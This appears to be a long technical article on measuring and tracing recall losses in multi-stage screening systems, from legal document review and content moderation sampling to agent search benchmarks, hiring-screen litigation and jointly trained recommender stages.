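Real reviews show similar gaps. The same article reports a 2024 comparison on 169,000 documents, in which recall estimates based only on discards were up to 36 percentage points too high. In the worst case, the discard sample put recall at 91% and a fuller sample put it at 55%.

Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 test by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. A team of 24 reviewers worked through the documents that a model ranked highest. A sample of the unread documents contained nothing relevant, so the software reported a recall of 100%. An expert then labelled 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, and by his labels the team had found only 64% of the relevant ones. Reviewers had wrongly marked some relevant documents as irrelevant,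 and the model then learned from those labels. The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the true recall could plausibly be from 53% to 74%.

Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling every group of documents, including those the lawyers marked as relevant. Judges in two large American cases, one about assaults on Uber passengers and one about insulin prices, ordered this kind of sampling after a company proposed to sample only the documents it had screened out.

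The table applies the method to the imaginary moderation system described earlier, using Grossman and Cormack's sample sizes.

| Group of posts | Posts | Sampled | Violations in the sample | Estimated violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selected by the later stage | 750 | 400 | 384 | 720 |
| Rejected by the later stage | 2,250 | 400 | 14 | 79 |
| Screened out by the early stage | 97,000 | 1,600 | 3 | 182 |

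The estimated end-to-end recall is 73% (720 out of 981), and the estimated recall of the early stage is 81% (799 out of 981). The true figures are 72% and 80%. But the estimate in the last row is based on three posts, and an interval for that row alone runs from about 38 to 530 missed violations. End-to-end recall could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 86%, even though two-thirds of the labels were already used for that row.

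### When targets are very rare

Suppose an early stage has discarded 10 million items and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are targets. An auditor labels a random sample of 1,000. Each sampled item has a 99.9% chance of not being a target, so the chance of finding no targets is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

A random sample that contains no targets still sets an upper limit on the elusion rate, the share of screened-out items that are targets. Ahmadia and colleagues calculate this limit with the *rule of three*. If n randomly chosen items contain no targets, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This is because a sample contains no targets with probability (1 − e)ⁿ when the elusion rate is e, and that probability falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. In this example, a sample of 1,000 from 10 million screened-out items gives a limit of 0.3%, or 30,000 missed targets. If the system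 caught 12,000 targets, the auditor can conclude only that its recall is between 29% (12,000 out of 42,000) and 100%, when the true recall is 55%.

Finding one target in the sample would still leave a range of 18% to 98%. To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, the auditor would have to find roughly 100 of them, which would take 100,000 labels at this rate. The Twitter audit described earlier needed a very large sample for the same reason.

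Repeating the test can also mislead auditors. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common practice in which lawyers sample the unread documents and stop if none is relevant. Otherwise they add the sample to the model's training data, search further and test again. Each round gives them another chance to draw a sample with no relevant documents by luck. In the example above, even if the extra searching found nothing new, they would have a 75% chance of drawing such a sample within three rounds.

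### Putting labels where misses are likely

The auditor can get a more precise estimate from 1,000 labels by using the scores the system gave the discarded items. Most missed targets probably scored just below the threshold. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor groups the items by score, samples each group at its own rate, and scales each result up to the size of its group. The table assumes that the highest-scoring 5% of the discards contain 95% of the missed targets.

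| Group of discards | Items | Missed targets | Labels | Targets expected in the sample | Items that each label represents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 5% of scores | 500,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| The rest | 9,500,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.03 | 19,000 |

With simple random sampling, the estimated number of misses would typically be off by about 10,000, as much as the true number. With this design, the typical error is about 4,300. A simple random sample would need about 5,300 labels to be as accurate.

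If the auditor finds 10 targets in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 10,000 misses. The interval for the first group alone implies at least 4,800 misses, so recall is at most about 71%. The random sample, which contained no targets, could not rule out a recall of 100%.

The design is worse than a simple random sample at proving that recall is high enough. By the rule of three, if 500 labels from the second group turn up no targets, that group could still contain up to 57,000 misses. If a random sample of the whole pile turned up none, the limit would be 30,000 for the whole pile. The design tells the auditor more about the items most likely to be misses at the expense of the rest. If the early model confidently gave some kinds of target a very low score, those targets are all in the second group. Grouping items by a different model's scores would help if the two models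 make different mistakes.

### Pinterest's weighted sample

An auditor can go further and give every item its own chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts (called pins) that break a given rule. Each pin gets a weight:

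w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of times users saw the pin that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the weight. The small constant ε keeps pins with very low scores in the draw, and pins without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. The chance p of picking a pin on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

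A large language model then labels the sampled pins, with Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise. The estimated share of views that went to violations is:

Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

Dividing by p is the inverse-probability weighting described earlier, so the risk scores affect which pins the system examines but do not bias the result.

In the following example, every pin has 100 views, ν and γ are both 1, and ε is negligible.

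| Group of pins | Pins | Risk score | Weight of each pin | Draws | Violations found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low risk | 990,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| High risk | 10,000 | 0.99 | 99 | 500 | 250 |

Violations make up 25% of the sample, but a high-risk pin was 99 times as likely to be picked as a low-risk one, so each low-risk draw counts 99 times as much. The estimated share of views that are violations is (250 × 1 + 1 × 99) / (500 × 1 + 500 × 99), or 0.7%.

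A sample that ignored the risk scores would have contained about 7 violations instead of 251. The gain in precision is much smaller. The weighted estimate is only about as precise as one from 1,700 labels sampled without risk scores, because a single low-risk violation accounts for more than a quarter of it. If the sample had contained two such violations, or none, the estimate would have been very different. Dobi and colleagues warn of this effect when violations are very rare.

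Over a year of daily runs at Pinterest, using risk scores increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Typical settings use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, enough to detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in weekly prevalence. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence secret, so outsiders can judge how sensitive the measurement is but not how much harmful content users see.

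To audit a single early stage this way, a team would sample only the items that stage screened out and replace C with 1 in the estimate, so that every item counts equally, however many people saw it.

### Mistakes in the labels

When targets are rare, even a good labeller can distort the result. Let r be the share of true violations that the labeller recognises and f the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. If the measured rate is m, the corrected rate is:

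(m − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the measured violation rate is 0.7% and the labeller recognises 90% of violations. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless items, the corrected rate is 0.56%. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, the corrected rate is only 0.22%, so the measured rate is about three times too high even though the labeller is right about 99.5% of harmless items.

Pinterest prefers to monitor both error rates rather than correct its main figure. Specialists label a reference set, and people recheck a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues report that the language model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' and that it cost about 95% less per label. Because the language model is separate from the models that enforce the rules, it is less likely to miss the same content.

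### Why prevalence does not measure one stage

YouTube publishes a similar measure, the *Violative View Rate*. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, the company samples views each quarter and sends the videos to reviewers, who decide which ones break its rules. YouTube combines all its rules except those on spam into a single rate, whereas Pinterest estimates a separate rate for each policy every day. YouTube's rate can rise when the company bans something new, even if users watch the same videos as before. Meta released ml_sampler, software that combines model scores with random sampling much as Pinterest does.

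Measures like prevalence count harm that reached users, whichever part of the system let it through. The imaginary moderation system leaves 280 violations online, 200 because of the early stage and 80 because of the later one. If the early stage had missed 80 and the later one 200, prevalence would be the same, provided each post had the same number of views. Prevalence also includes views of posts that the platform later removed, and leaves out missed posts that nobody saw. A platform could halve its prevalence by recommending suspicious posts less often, without detecting any more violations.

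### Planting known items

An auditor can also send known targets through the system and count how many pass the early stage. This needs few labels, and the auditor can repeat it whenever the model changes.

The legal version is called the Target rule. Lawyers label random documents until they have found ten relevant ones. They then start a new search, without giving the model those ten labels, and stop once the search has found all ten. Lewis and colleagues calculate that this gives 95% confidence in a recall of at least 74%, since a search with lower recall would find all ten less than 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). To show a recall of 80% with the same confidence, the search would have to find 14 out of 14, or 45 out of 50. Because the rule requires finding every document, a single wrong label among the ten could keep the search going almost indefinitely.

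The calculation works only if the known items are a random sample of all the targets. Finding such items takes a lot of work. In one of Lewis and colleagues' test cases, lawyers would have had to read about 410 irrelevant documents for every relevant one. Targets the system has already caught can't be used instead, because they are the kinds it is good at catching.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 violations are obvious and 200 are disguised, and that the early stage passes on 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the disguised ones. It catches 760 obvious violations and 40 disguised ones, so its recall is 80%. If the auditor plants new examples in the same proportions as the caught violations, the stage will pass on about 91% of them, which overstates its recall. The auditor can use planted items to detect that a stage has stopped recognising something it used to catch, but can trust the recall they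 produce only if he or she knows that they represent the targets the system faces.

### Comparing separate searches

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch have marks. The same method, called *capture–recapture*, can estimate how many targets two searches have both missed. If one search finds A targets, another finds B, and M are in both sets, the estimated total is:

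N = A × B / M

If two models each find 900 of 1,000 targets and make independent errors, they will have about 810 in common, and the formula will give a total of 1,000. If both miss the same 100, they will have all 900 in common, and the formula will give 900, leaving out the 100 they missed. The method therefore depends on the searches making independent errors, but the evidence on shared errors showed that two models often make the same ones.

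Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, used a version for several searches. It needs only f₁, the number of targets that exactly one search has found, and f₂, the number that exactly two have found:

estimated number missed = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Finding many targets only once suggests that others were missed. In one test, five classifiers searched 2,481 documents collected for a scientific literature review, 120 of them relevant. After 500 documents, they had found 92 relevant ones, 40 of them found by only one classifier and 33 by two. The formula gives 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24 missed documents, for an estimated total of 116. The 95% interval was 103 to 145, which includes the true total of 120.

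This version allows some documents to be harder to find than others, but in that case it gives only a lower limit on the total. If every search has almost no chance of finding a certain kind of document, the counts will barely reflect it. The second search should therefore work as differently as possible from the early stage being audited, for example by pairing word matching with embeddings, or user reports with a classifier. It also has to cover the items that the early stage discarded, and someone has to check that the targets it finds are real.

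### Labelling without seeing the verdict

All of these methods except planting need people or models to label items, and labellers tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. Huang and colleagues measured this while building the test set for Google's overlay detector. To save time, they showed annotators each page with a verdict from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, and asked them to confirm or correct it. They later had 289 of the pages labelled again from the screenshots alone. The two sets of labels differed on 12 pages, and on 11 of those the first label matched Gemini's verdict.

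Twelve of the 289 pages were enough to change the conclusion. On long pages, Gemini's F1 score was 88.9% by the assisted labels and 63.6% by the blind ones. The smaller detector scored 92.9% by the blind labels, although Gemini had done better on long pages in the full assisted set. The blind comparison rested on only six pages where one model was right and the other wrong, so Huang and colleagues repeated it on new pages. Of 19 overlays on long or otherwise difficult pages, Gemini missed 15 and the detector missed 3.

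In an audit of discarded items, the earlier verdict is always "not a target", so this bias hides misses and makes recall look better than it is. Hiding the verdict isn't enough if the labellers know that every item was discarded. Grossman and Cormack therefore shuffle the samples from all groups together and don't tell the expert where a document came from, how the model scored it or what anyone decided about it before.

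Blind labels can also be wrong. After Redgrave's expert labelled 1,000 documents, the researchers showed him an AI system's reasoning about some he had marked irrelevant, and he changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron points out that the expert may have originally missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or the AI's reasoning may have led him to change some labels that were correct. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because there was no second expert and nobody asked him to reconsider the documents he had marked relevant.

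Disagreement between experts also limits the recall an auditor can measure. Grossman and Cormack estimate that a single qualified reviewer, working without software or quality checks, would be unlikely to get much above 70% recall when measured against another reviewer's labels. A search with a measured recall of 75% may therefore be very good.

### Carrying out an audit

An audit depends on what the team logs beforehand. Pinterest stores each day's sampled items with their weights, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model behind each label. An early stage needs a somewhat longer list:

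| Record | What to log |
|---|---|
| Every item | Identifier, time, early-stage score, threshold, model version, and the stage or rule that ended its handling |
| Discarded items | The content itself, or a random share of it if storage or privacy rules prevent keeping everything |
| Sampled items | Group, chance of selection and, for prevalence, number of views |
| Labels | Who or what made each label, the version of the rules, the first blind label and any later change |

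With these records, an audit can follow these steps:

1. Before drawing any sample, write down what counts as a target, what recall the system should reach and how many rounds of testing to allow.
2. Divide all the items by where their handling ended: selected at the end, rejected by a later stage, or screened out by an early one. Split the screened-out items further by score, preferably the score of a different model.
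3. Draw a random sample from every group. Use more labels where misses are likely, but keep enough for the low-scoring items to set a useful limit on what they could contain.
4. Shuffle the samples together, hide all scores and earlier decisions, and have two people label each item independently. Ask a third to settle disagreements without showing them which label came from whom.
5. Estimate the number of targets in each group by counting each one found as one over its chance of selection. Use labels from the reference set to correct for known labelling errors.
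6. Divide the targets among the survivors by all targets to get the early stage's recall, and the targets selected at the end by all targets to get end-to-end recall. Report an interval for each. Where a sample contained no targets, use the rule of three for the upper limit instead of assuming that nothing was missed.
7. Plant known items and run a second, different search over the discards. If either one reveals a kind of target that the sample did not contain, add a group for it and sample that group separately.
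8. Read the missed items as well as counting them. Grossman and Cormack warn that most relevant documents tend to resemble one another, so a search can have good recall and still leave out a small group that matters more than the rest.
9. After changing the system, draw a new sample and publish the results of every round, including the ones that failed.

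## How can a loss be traced to the stage that caused it?

A final score cannot show which stage caused a loss. The hypothetical moderation system described earlier finds 72% of violations because its early stage passes on 80% of them and its later stage selects 90% of those. If the two stages swapped recall rates, the system would still find 72%, but the team would have to repair the later stage instead of the early one.

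The final result cannot be predicted from separate tests of each stage, because it also depends on how much the stages' misses overlap and, in search, on how many distractors the early stage removes. A team therefore needs to score both the individual stages and the final result on the same cases.

### Following the same items through every stage

*INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that traces losses to the stage that caused them in AI agents that search scientific literature. For each of 476 computer science papers, a language model turned the title and abstract into a description of the problem, without the solution. The agent gets this description, searches papers published at least three months before the original, and submits a ranked list of up to ten. The targets are up to ten earlier papers that the original cited and that language models graded as contributing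 to it. The agent never sees the original paper or the grades.

Each target in the list adds its grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), so it counts for less further down. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score from 0 to 1. The researchers calculate this score three times:

- *Exposed gain* is the score the agent would have had if it had submitted all the targets its searches returned, in the best order.
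- *Selected gain* is the score it would have had if it had put the targets it did submit in the best order.
- The final score is the one its list actually earned.

The losses are the differences between them:

- exposure loss = 1 − exposed gain
- selection loss = exposed gain − selected gain
- ranking loss = selected gain − final score

Suppose a problem has three targets, A, B and C, with grades of 3, 2 and 1. The best possible total is 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or 4.76.

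| What the agent does | Best or actual total | Score | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Its searches return B and C but not A | 2/1 + 1/1.58 = 2.63 | 0.55 | 0.45 (exposure) |
| It submits B but leaves out C | 2/1 = 2 | 0.42 | 0.13 (selection) |
| It ranks B third, behind two irrelevant papers | 2/2 = 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 (ranking) |

The next table gives the average losses for the agents that Ding and colleagues tested.

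| Model | Exposure loss | Selection loss | Ranking loss | Final score | Problems with no target found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.520 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.284 | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.677 | 0.054 | 0.080 | 0.189 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.674 | 0.093 | 0.069 | 0.164 | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.710 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.151 | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.816 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.110 | 52.5% |
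| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.082 | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, fine-tuned | 0.749 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 29.4% |

Every model lost the most at the exposure stage. Perfect selection and ranking would have raised Claude Opus 5's score only from 0.284 to 0.480. Searching more often is not enough to close the gap, since Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 35 tool calls per problem and Claude Opus 5 made 21.

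The later losses are harder to compare because they depend on how much reached each stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost only 0.036 at selection, compared with 0.094 for Claude Opus 5, because its search had exposed less gain to begin with. Both models kept 80% of the gain they had exposed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol exposed nearly the same amount, but Sonnet kept 83% of it and GPT-5.6-Sol kept 71%, which reflects a real difference in selection.

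The breakdown also shows which stage an improvement came from. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on successful searches for a separate set of earlier papers, and its final score doubled. Exposed gain rose by 64%, the share kept at selection by 12% and ranking quality by 11%, so most of the improvement came from better searching.

Some of the exposure loss may not be a real loss. The targets come from the citations of a single paper, so a useful paper that points to a different solution counts as irrelevant. The figures also don't show why an agent missed a target. The agent may have written a poor query, or the search engine may have ranked the right paper too low. Ding and colleagues note that telling these causes apart requires changing part of the system and seeing what happens.

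### Replacing one stage's output with the correct one

Oracle substitution replaces one stage's output with the correct output to see how much the final result improves. When GPT-4.1 received all the right documents for BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy rose from 35% to 93%. The table applies the method to the moderation system, assuming that the later stage would recognise 90% of the extra violations that a perfect early stage would pass to it.

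| Stages replaced with perfect ones | Violations found | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 720 | – |
| Early stage only | 900 | 180 |
| Later stage only | 800 | 80 |
| Both | 1,000 | 280 |

The two separate gains add up to 260, but repairing both stages gains 280. Both stages would miss the other 20 violations, so repairing only one stage would not recover them. If the stages have recalls r₁ and r₂, this extra gain is (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) of all targets, which here is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

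The gains from separate repairs can also add up to more than the repairs would achieve together. Suppose 50 questions fail in a RAG system because users misspell a name and the search engine matches only exact spellings. Correcting the spelling would fix all 50, and so would a more tolerant search engine. Adding the two gains would give 100 repaired questions, but only 50 failed. A team considering several repairs should therefore test them together as well as separately.

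Oracle substitution works only if someone knows the correct output of the stage. For a search step, this means knowing which documents are relevant. The correct output is harder to identify for a step that writes a search query, because many different queries could work.

A perfect output can also be unrealistic. A language model that receives only the right documents doesn't have to ignore the distractors that any real search would return. Replacing one retrieved document with the missing one, and keeping the rest, better shows what a realistic repair would achieve.

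### Replaying a failed case

An agent's later searches depend on its earlier ones, so correcting one may change all that follow. To see the full effect, a team can *replay* a case by loading the logged record up to a chosen step, changing that step and letting the agent continue from there.

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) used replay to test how well different methods find the source of a failure. They recorded agents answering questions that take several searches, planted a fault in one search and let the agent continue. Some faults were easy to see in the record, such as an empty result, irrelevant documents, a false claim or outdated evidence. Others changed a single fact in documents that stayed relevant.

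One question asks for the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. The agent's first search found the birth country, Indonesia, its second found the new country, East Timor, and its third found the president, Francisco Guterres. The researchers then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second search's results. The agent continued from there and answered that the president's name was not provided.

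Four methods tried to identify the faulty search. All of them had the correct answer to the question:

- The *coverage check* blames the first search whose results contain too few words of the correct answer.
- The *judge* is a language model that receives the whole record and names a search.
- *Frozen repair* reruns one search on the original documents, keeps all the other results as they were and asks the agent for a new answer. It tries the searches in order and blames the first one whose repair makes the answer correct.
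- *Regenerated repair* does the same, but lets the agent redo everything after the repaired search.

In the East Timor case, only frozen repair correctly traced the failure to the second search. The coverage check and regenerated repair traced it to the first, and the judge traced it to the third. The table shows the share of failures that each method traced to the right search when the researchers had changed a single fact.

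| Method | Fault in first search (91 failures) | Fault in second search (51 failures) | Fault in third search (35 failures) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage check | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Frozen repair | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Regenerated repair | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

The coverage check nearly always blames the first search, because that search's results seldom contain the final answer, and this is the only reason it was right when the first search was at fault. On the second search, the difference between the judge and frozen repair could be due to chance. Accuracy improved little when faults were easier to see. When such a fault was in the second or third search, the judge and frozen repair found it in 25% to 48% of failures, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three searches at random.

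Both kinds of repair can identify the wrong search as the cause. If the first search returns the wrong country, the second will look up that country, and frozen repair of the first leaves the second's bad results in place. Regenerated repair, by contrast, has the agent rerun the second search after the first is repaired, which can remove a fault planted in the second. The method then attributes the failure to the first search, which probably explains its score of 14%.

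A fault in the record also didn't necessarily cause the wrong answer, because agents often recover from faults. On the MuSiQue questions, they still answered correctly after 82% to 84% of the easily visible faults. After a changed fact, they answered correctly about 70% of the time if the change was in the first or second search, but only 27% if it was in the third.

Natural faults are likely to be harder to trace than these planted ones. Pothuru and colleagues planted one fault at a time and left the document collection intact, so repeating a search could retrieve the right fact. In a working system, the collection may contain the error, so a repeated search would return the same bad result. Several steps may also have failed at once, and all four methods relied on knowing the correct answer, which is often unavailable.

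A model's output also varies from one run to the next. The researchers had not yet replayed cases without any change, so some failures may have had nothing to do with the planted fault. A team that uses replay should run each case several times both with and without the change.

### Predicting the effect of a new early stage from old logs

A recommender's designers seldom have correct answers to check its choices against, because they learn whether a user likes an item only by showing it. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the logs of one system to estimate how well a different one would have performed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, apply it at Amazon to *candidate generators*, the early stages that choose which items a ranker will consider. They point out that the usual measures, such as recall, don't account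 for the ranker, which decides what users see.

The method needs a log in which the final choice was partly random and the chance of each choice is known. It multiplies the outcome of each logged choice by a weight and takes the average. The weight is:

w = (chance that the ranker would choose the item from the new candidates) / (chance that the logged system chose it from the old ones)

Suppose the old generator offers items A and B, and the logged system shows each one half the time. Users click on A 24% of the time and on B 10%. A new generator would offer B and C, and the ranker would choose B 40% of the time and C 60%. If users would click on C 30% of the time, the new system's true click rate would be 22%. But the log contains no clicks on C, because nobody has seen it. The table shows three ways of dealing with this.

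| Method | Treatment of C | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimated click rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain weighting | Counts C as getting no clicks | 0 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Intersection | Assumes the ranker always chooses B | 0 | 2 | 10% |
| Proxy | Uses clicks on A, the old item most like C | 1.2 | 0.8 | 18.4% |

The proxy method gives the closest estimate here because C really is similar to A. If C only looked similar and users disliked it, its estimate would be too high. Wang and colleagues also combine each method with a model that predicts users' responses and use the weighted log to correct the model's errors.

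The test of the combined methods used data from an online fashion shop with 80 items. Half of the items were removed from the log, and each method then estimated the response rate of a system that could choose from all 80. The typical error was 0.13 percentage points with plain weighting, but the intersection and proxy methods were almost equal, at 0.075 and 0.070. When the log contained only 30% of the items, the proxy method's average squared error was about a seventh of the intersection method's and a fiftieth of plain weighting's.

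New items, which the old generator never offered, caused most of the remaining error. With the proxy method and no prediction model, the error from new items was 2 to 64 times the error from old ones, depending on how finely the researchers had grouped similar items. The estimate for a new item has to rely on similar items or on a prediction, and the log has no data for checking either. This is a serious limitation for a team trying to repair early errors, because a better generator is meant to find the kinds of item the old one missed.

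### Does a good final result excuse a faulty stage?

A later stage can sometimes balance the totals after an early stage has excluded too many members of one group, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). To become permanent supervisors at a state agency, candidates first had to pass a written test. The agency then chose among those who passed, based on their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. An appeals court found that the agency had also used an affirmative-action programme, but the state disputed this.

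| Group | Candidates | Passed the test | Promoted | Promoted, as a share of those who passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 48 | 26 (54%) | 11 (22.9%) | 42% |
| White | 259 | 206 (80%) | 35 (13.5%) | 17% |

The pass rate for Black candidates was 68% of the rate for white candidates. Federal guidelines generally treated anything below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Four Black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the test, and they sued. About a month before trial, the state made its promotions and then argued that the "bottom line", which favoured Black candidates, was a complete defence.

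The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to classify people in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race. The majority reasoned that the four employees had a right to compete on job-related criteria, and that promoting other Black candidates did not help them. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

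Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the employees had relied on group pass rates to prove discrimination, so the state should have been allowed to answer with group figures for the whole process. He warned that employers might abandon tests or adopt quotas. He also pointed out that an employer could avoid the ruling by merging the test score into one overall decision, which would leave no separate stage to challenge.

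In 1991, Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII. People who sue must normally identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but they can challenge the whole decision-making process if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

Federal enforcement now seems to be weakening. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. Withdrawing them would not change the law or overturn *Teal*, and people can still bring their own lawsuits.

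### A lawsuit over automated hiring screens

One such lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that many employers use to screen job applications. The plaintiff says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge let most of the newly added claims proceed (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). One of them alleges that the software can reject people for indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in their work history. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

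In November, Workday asked the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. The judge has not yet ruled, and a hearing is due in March 2027.

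Workday also argues that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence. People usually join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so their accounts can't show whether the feature made rejection more likely. Measuring the feature's effect by age would require knowing which applicants the software scored, how old they were and what happened to each.

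Employers' regular reports to the government would not fill this gap, because they cover the people a company hired, not the applicants a screen rejected. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), tens of thousands of private companies have had to submit yearly demographic figures on their workforce for 60 years, and the Trump administration wants to end this requirement.

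### Breaking losses down by group

Equal final results can hide different faults in any multi-stage system. Suppose a moderation system handles posts in two languages, each with 1,000 violations.

| Language | Violations passed on by the early stage | Violations selected by the later stage | End-to-end recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 900 (90%) | 450 (50% of 900) | 45% |
| Second | 500 (50%) | 450 (90% of 500) | 45% |
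| Both together | 1,400 (70%) | 900 (64% of 1,400) | 45% |

The system finds the same share of violations in both languages, but the first language needs a better later stage and the second needs a better early one. The combined figures hide this difference and make both stages look mediocre. If the team improved only the later stage, recall in the second language could never rise above 50%.

To compare a stage's errors across groups, an auditor needs the stage's recall for each group, which requires labelling screened-out items from every group. Pass rates like those in *Teal* are not enough, because a lower pass rate shows that the stage drops a larger share of a group, and those drops may be correct.

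Small groups need their own samples. Only four Hispanic candidates took the Connecticut test and three passed, so one more failure would have cut their pass rate from 75% to 50%. Likewise, an audit sample that contains only a few missed violations is too small to compare recall between languages.

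## Which designs make early errors rarer or recoverable?

A team that has traced its losses to the early stage can train that stage to miss fewer targets, let it pass on more items, remove it, or give discarded items another chance. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the stages together | Every stage learns to keep the same targets | Training data from every stage | Targets that the training labels leave out |
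| Sharing computation between stages | The early stage can afford to pass on more items | Extra memory and new serving software | Items dropped before the shared model runs |
| One generative model | Retrieval and ranking are no longer separate | Rebuilding the whole system | Items the model never generates |
| Thresholds chosen from a labelled sample | The error rate has a limit, with stated confidence | New labels for each batch of data | Rare targets, unless the limit is on missed targets |
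| Random pass-through | Discarded items get labels | Extra checks, or worse results for some users | Targets that the later stage also misses |
| Parallel searches | One method finds what another misses | More searches and more candidates | Items that every method misses |
| Agents that search the raw text | The agent can try again in a different way | Many more steps in large collections | Documents whose wording the agent does not guess |

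### Training the stages together

Engineers often train an early model to reproduce the ranker's full order. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Neural Ranking Framework* (2023) that this is too hard for a small model, which only has to pass on the items the ranker would choose. Their method trains one stage at Kuaishou mainly for recall.

LCRON, a later method from the same company, trains several stages together. For each item, it estimates the chance p₁ that the early model would select it from all the candidates, and the chance p₂ that the later model would. Wang and colleagues use p₁ × p₂ as a cautious estimate of the item's chance of surviving both stages. It is cautious because the later stage has fewer items to choose from once the early stage has removed some. Training then tries to reduce a loss for each item:

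- for a target item, −ln(p₁ × p₂)
- for any other item, −ln(1 − p₁ × p₂)

Suppose an irrelevant item has a 90% chance of passing the early stage but only a 5% chance of passing the later one. Its chance of passing both is 4.5%, so its joint loss is about 0.05. If the team trained the early model alone, the same item would have a loss of 2.3. The joint loss therefore does little to train the early model to reject items that the later model will reject anyway.

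An ordinary top-q selection either keeps or drops each item, so training cannot improve it gradually. LCRON replaces this selection with a smooth approximation that gives each item a probability of landing at each rank, then adds up the probabilities for the top q ranks. A second loss trains each model separately to recognise targets, because the joint loss gives too weak a signal when an item's chance of passing one stage is close to zero.

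Wang and colleagues tested LCRON on RecFlow, the Kuaishou dataset that includes dropped videos. Each request had 40 videos, 10 of which were targets. The early model kept 30 videos, and the later model kept 20 of those 30. The middle column below is the end-to-end recall divided by the early model's recall.

| Training method | Early model's recall | Later model's recall on survivors | End-to-end recall |
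|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training of each model | 97.1% | 88.0% | 85.4% |
| FS-LambdaLoss, the best existing method | 96.9% | 89.4% | 86.7% |
| LCRON | 97.0% | 90.0% | 87.3% |

The whole gain came from the later model. The early model had to drop only a quarter of the videos and already kept 97% of the targets, so it had little room to improve. In a three-stage version, LCRON raised end-to-end recall from 71.9% to 73.9%, again without improving the first model's recall. These tests support training the stages together, but they do not show that this makes early errors rarer.

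A 15-day live test in Kuaishou's advertising system gives better evidence on that point, because it used LCRON only in matching and pre-ranking, the two earliest stages. Revenue was 4.1% higher than with FS-LambdaLoss, and conversions, such as purchases, were 1.6% higher. But the earlier stages were trained to pick the ads that the existing ranking stage had selected, so they may also learn that stage's mistakes.

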